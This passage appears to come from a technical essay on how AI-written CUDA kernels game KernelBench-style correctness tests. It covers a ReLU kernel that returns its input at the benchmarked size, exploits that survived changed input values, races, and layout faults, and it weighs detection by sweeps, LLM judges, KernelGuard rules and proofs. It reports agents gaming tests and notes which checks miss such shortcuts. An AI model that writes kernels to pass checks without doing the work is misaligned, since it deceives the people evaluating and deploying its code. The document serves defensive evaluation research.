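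Suppose a sweep keeps KernelBench's values, none of which is negative, and tests a thousand sizes, including the original one. The kernel passes at all of them, 999 times with the genuine ReLU and once with the shortcut. Changing the values helps only if the test does it at the original size:

| | Values from 0 to 1 | Values of both signs |
|---|---|---|
| 4096 × 393216 | Passes | Fails |
| Any other size | Passes | Passes |

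Zhang and colleagues caught the kernel by negating the inputs at the original size, which gave errors of up to 1.0.

Timing also exposes this kernel. Reading and writing 1.61 billion 32-bit numbers takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 GPU that ran these tests. The kernel was 374 times as fast as PyTorch, so if PyTorch took 7 milliseconds, the kernel took about 0.02. A sweep that measures speed would also show the speedup disappear at every other size. Another simple check is whether the output shares memory with the input, since PyTorch's ReLU returns a new tensor.

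Faults that appear only with certain input values are fairly common in KernelBench. For 35 of its 250 tasks, at least one of the seven frozen models that Zhang and colleagues tested wrote a kernel that passed with the usual values and failed with changed ones. Some of these faults are ordinary numerical mistakes. For example, one GPT-5.5 kernel normalises groups of channels and computes their variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which can lose most of its accuracy when the two terms are nearly equal. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 with values between 0 and 1, but reached 0.236 when the values were tripled. Tests that changed only the tensor sizes would probably have missed this fault.

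### Four exploits that survived the changed values

Four kernels that Zhang and colleagues classed as genuine exploits passed even their tests with tripled, shrunken and negated inputs:

| Task | Model | Speedup | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | Kimi K2.6 | 8.3 | Applies the targets to rows instead of columns |
| Cumulative product | GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | Stops multiplying once the product is zero |
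| NetVLAD, which summarises features by cluster | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | Assumes the length of a vector instead of computing it |
| LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.02 | Starts from zeros instead of random numbers |

The hinge loss error averages out over the huge original matrix but shows up on small or lopsided ones. Well-chosen input values would also expose it at the original size. For example, suppose half the targets are 1 and the rest are −1, and the predictions are 0.9 in columns with target 1 and 0.1 in the others. The correct loss is 0.6, but the kernel returns about 1.0. Multiplying every input by the same constant can't create this pattern.

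The cumulative product kernel computes running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. With values between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for a 32-bit number after roughly 100 steps and rounds to zero. The kernel stops there because it has already filled the output with zeros. This gives the right answer for finite inputs, since zero times any finite number is zero. But an infinity or an invalid number later in the row would change PyTorch's answer and not the kernel's.

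A sweep would therefore find no wrong answers here, but it could find a slowdown. In a row of 50 numbers the product rarely reaches zero, so the kernel has to do all the multiplications. Long rows of numbers close to 1 would be a harder test, because a single thread would have to process the whole row. Zhang and colleagues time kernels only on the original values. They also write that the product reaches zero in all four of their value tests. That can't be right for the tripled values, because numbers between 0 and 3 make the product grow by about 10% per step on average, until it overflows. According to a footnote, they dropped two tests because of invalid or infinite reference outputs or errors, and one of these was a tripled test for "Problem 90", this task's number.

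NetVLAD scales one vector per cluster to length 1, joins the vectors and scales the result to length 1 again. With K clusters, the joined vector normally has length $\sqrt{K}$, so the kernel divides by $\sqrt{K}$. This gives the wrong result when a cluster's vector is all zeros. The kernel uses the actual K, so it would pass tests with ordinary values at any number of clusters.

Even a test with an empty cluster could miss the error at the original size. With one of 32 clusters empty, the outputs are 1.6% too small. A typical output is about 0.008, so the error is about 0.0001, well within the tolerance of 0.001. With two clusters of eight features each, one of them empty, the outputs are 29% too small and the error is around 0.1. A test therefore needs both an empty cluster and a small size to catch this fault reliably.

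The LSTM kernel passes even though it starts from zeros, because after 512 steps the starting state has almost no influence. Tests with sequences of one or two steps would show a large difference between the kernel and the reference. But the reference draws a new random starting state on each call, so at those lengths its own outputs would also differ between calls. A fair test has to give both programs the same starting state, and then the kernel's use of zeros no longer matters. Zhang and colleagues call this case borderline.

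### Data types and memory layout

KernelBench and similar benchmarks also fix the data type, as Sarkar points out. In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the sizes fixed and varied almost everything else. They collected 838 published CUDA kernels, including 85 from CUDA-L1, and 548 passed five random tests. With more varied values and conditions, 136 of those 548 failed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and another 362 failed only with 16-bit numbers.

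The 136 matter more, because most of the 362 only reject 16-bit input, which their developers never promised to support. Rejecting the input also makes the failure obvious, as a guard does when it rejects an unsupported size. The collection isn't a random sample, so neither figure gives a general failure rate.

Code can also pass tests at every size without running its custom kernel. One file in the collection defines a CUDA kernel, but its `forward` function calls only PyTorch layers. In a separate check, Li and colleagues found a shape error in custom code that the passing tests had never run.

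Tests at many sizes can miss silent errors caused by memory layout. PyTorch can transpose a matrix without moving its numbers, by changing only how it looks them up. If the rows are (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the transposed rows are (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), but memory still holds the numbers from 1 to 6 in order. A kernel written for contiguous rows reads (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), so its row sums are 3, 7 and 11 instead of 5, 7 and 9. KernelBench's generators create fresh, contiguous tensors, so a size sweep built on them would never trigger this fault.

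A tensor can also be a view of a small part of a larger block of memory. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that loads eight bias values at a time. If the bias has only one value, the kernel also reads the seven unrelated numbers after it. Memory checkers can miss these reads, as they can miss a read from one PyTorch tensor into another. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) reports out-of-bounds reads in a model-written convolution kernel that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. Those reads are harmless on current GPUs but might not be on future hardware.

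### Races between threads

A race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes their order. The result can then depend on timing. *ProofWright* (2025) describes a sigmoid kernel written by GPT-4.1 that passed repeated tests even though threads from three blocks write to the same locations while handling leftover elements.

Some race conditions depend on the input's values rather than its size. One kernel in *KernelArmor* reads an entry from a cache and then clears it. If two positions in the input refer to the same entry, one block can clear it before another has read it, and the second block gets zeros. Tests in which every position refers to a different entry would miss this at every size.

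Repeating a test on the same input catches many races. In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) had an agent plant synchronization faults in KernelBench kernels, producing 143 faulty kernels that ran. Their tester runs a kernel several times, delays selected memory operations and compares the results bit for bit. It caught 92 of the faults, 90 of them without delays. Of the 51 it missed, 28 never changed the final result, 20 were between threads too closely coupled for the tool to separate, and 3 were in code that never ran.

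Planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. In three very large kernels that combine many steps of a model, the tester found four unreported problems, but only one showed up reliably without delays. Bitwise comparison can also reject correct code. The earlier row-sum kernel adds numbers with `atomicAdd` in whatever order the threads arrive, so its rounding can differ between runs. Only one of the 100 KernelBench kernels in *RESOLVE* adds floating-point numbers this way.

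### Kernels that fail when combined

A kernel can pass its tests alone and fail when combined with other generated kernels. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks that build on each other, from single operations to fused operators to complete layers and blocks of a model. Five agents first optimised each task separately, with production code for all the lower-level parts. For each agent, Oliaro and colleagues then combined the kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the production code.

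Of the 71 winning kernels for layers and blocks, 26 (37%) gave wrong results or errors when generated parts replaced the production ones. Codex wrote 13 of these. Among the fused operators, which have fewer parts, 29 of 246 winners failed (12%). A layer kernel may rely on details of the production parts, such as how they store their weights, and small errors within each part's tolerance may add up. When the agents rewrote the higher-level kernels to use their finished lower-level ones, they produced 80 correct winners for layers and blocks, compared with the 45 that had still worked after the parts were replaced. Four of the five agents used frozen models. The fifth, Dr. Kernel, was trained by reinforcement learning but had only one winner at this level.

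Oliaro and colleagues also put the winning kernels into 11 complete models. Only 22 of the 110 deployments ran correctly without changes. They removed kernels until the models worked, and could identify the cause for 245 removals, counting a kernel once for each model it was removed from. In 127 of these cases the kernel crashed on the model's real inputs, and in another 84 it conflicted with PyTorch's compiler, for example by fixing a batch size that should vary.

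Some of these failures depend on tensor size, and a multi-size test had missed them. The kernel tests covered up to five recorded cases per operator, including the smallest, median and largest. Some operators had thousands of distinct cases in real use, so running the whole model reached sizes and combinations that the five didn't.

### Varied values, judges and screening rules

Varying the input values is the most direct complement to a size sweep, provided the test also varies them at the measured size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate their fixed changes. They suggest having a language model read each kernel, identify its assumptions and write inputs that violate them. This method could have produced the patterned predictions for the hinge loss. But if a search loop reports which tests failed, the next version of the kernel may be fitted to those tests too.

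Language models can also judge the code directly. A branch that returns the input at exactly one size is easy to spot in the source, even though a sweep would miss it. But the judges' reasoning isn't always reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the cumulative product kernel for supposedly outputting zeros instead of the real products when inputs are 1 or larger. This is wrong, because the loop stops only after the product has reached zero. GPT-5.5 gave the correct reason, which is that the kernel ignores any infinities or invalid numbers after that point. A judge's verdict is therefore most useful when it leads to an input that makes the kernel fail.

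Static screening searches the source code for known patterns, which takes little enough compute to run on very large numbers of kernels. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, combined expert-written rules with hardware speed limits and a language-model judge. When the judge reports a new exploit with high confidence, they add a rule for it. The released package, *KernelGuard*, is the rule-based detector.

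They used the system in three AMD kernel competitions. Hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in who took part or what they submitted could explain some of the drop. The figures also count only hacks that somebody recognised.

A rule that flagged every comparison with a benchmark size would catch the ReLU shortcut, but it would also flag legitimate kernels that use such a comparison to choose their tile size. The rule would have to examine what each branch computes to tell the two apart.

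### What a proof covers

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody tested. KernelArmor has a language model annotate a kernel with the conditions it needs, and a verifier then checks memory accesses and synchronization under those conditions. If a kernel uses a buffer that holds 4,096 numbers, a proof would need a condition such as n ≤ 4096, which makes the size limit explicit. But a loop that stops after 4,096 numbers in a longer row makes no invalid memory access, so the kernel can pass this kind of check and still return the wrong sum.

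Chatterjee and colleagues' verifier proved 11.4% of 740 implementations safe and reported potential bugs in 78.6%. Some of those bugs may occur only on inputs that the surrounding program never sends. When the verifier was part of an agent's optimisation loop, all 77 runs ended with a verified kernel and kept 99% of the average speedup. But strict rules can reject harmless code. *LARK* (2026), another proof-based system, rejected a production softmax kernel because of a race in which the thread discards the value it reads.

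RESOLVE goes further and checks that a kernel computes the right function. An agent rewrites the kernel and its reference as simpler programs with as little parallelism as possible. Each rewrite must match its original bit for bit on every test input. The agent then translates both rewrites into a language for verified GPU code, with another bitwise check, and proves that they compute the same formula on real numbers.

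The guarantee covers one size at a time. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues assume fixed tensor sizes because developers usually tune kernels, and often recompile them, for the sizes they will use. A kernel whose loop always ends at 4,096 could therefore pass at 4,096. Even a proof that held for every size wouldn't remove this limit, because the tests that connect the proof to the original kernel run at only one size. The full process took a median of 143 minutes per kernel, so nine sizes would take about 21 hours unless the agent could reuse its proofs.

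RESOLVE checks only one size, but at that size it is much better than a sweep at catching errors that depend on the input values. It should reject the ReLU shortcut, because returning the input is a different formula from ReLU. Among 100 kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and that passed KernelBench's tests, RESOLVE also found two empty ones, for ELU and hardtanh. Both activation functions leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues attribute the passes to loose tolerances, but if the code returned its input, test values between 0 and 1 would explain them just as well. In that case, a sweep with the same values would miss both kernels at every size.

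They took 14 of the 100 kernels through the whole process and proved 11 correct. Two of the other three used instructions that the proof language lacked. The third replaced an exponential with an approximation, so no proof of exact equality was possible, however small the error.

Proofs on real numbers also ignore rounding, so a kernel can pass one and still be badly inaccurate in practice. The normalisation kernel that was off by 0.236 computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. That formula is exact on real numbers, so the kernel should pass such a proof, although a single test with tripled values exposes the error.
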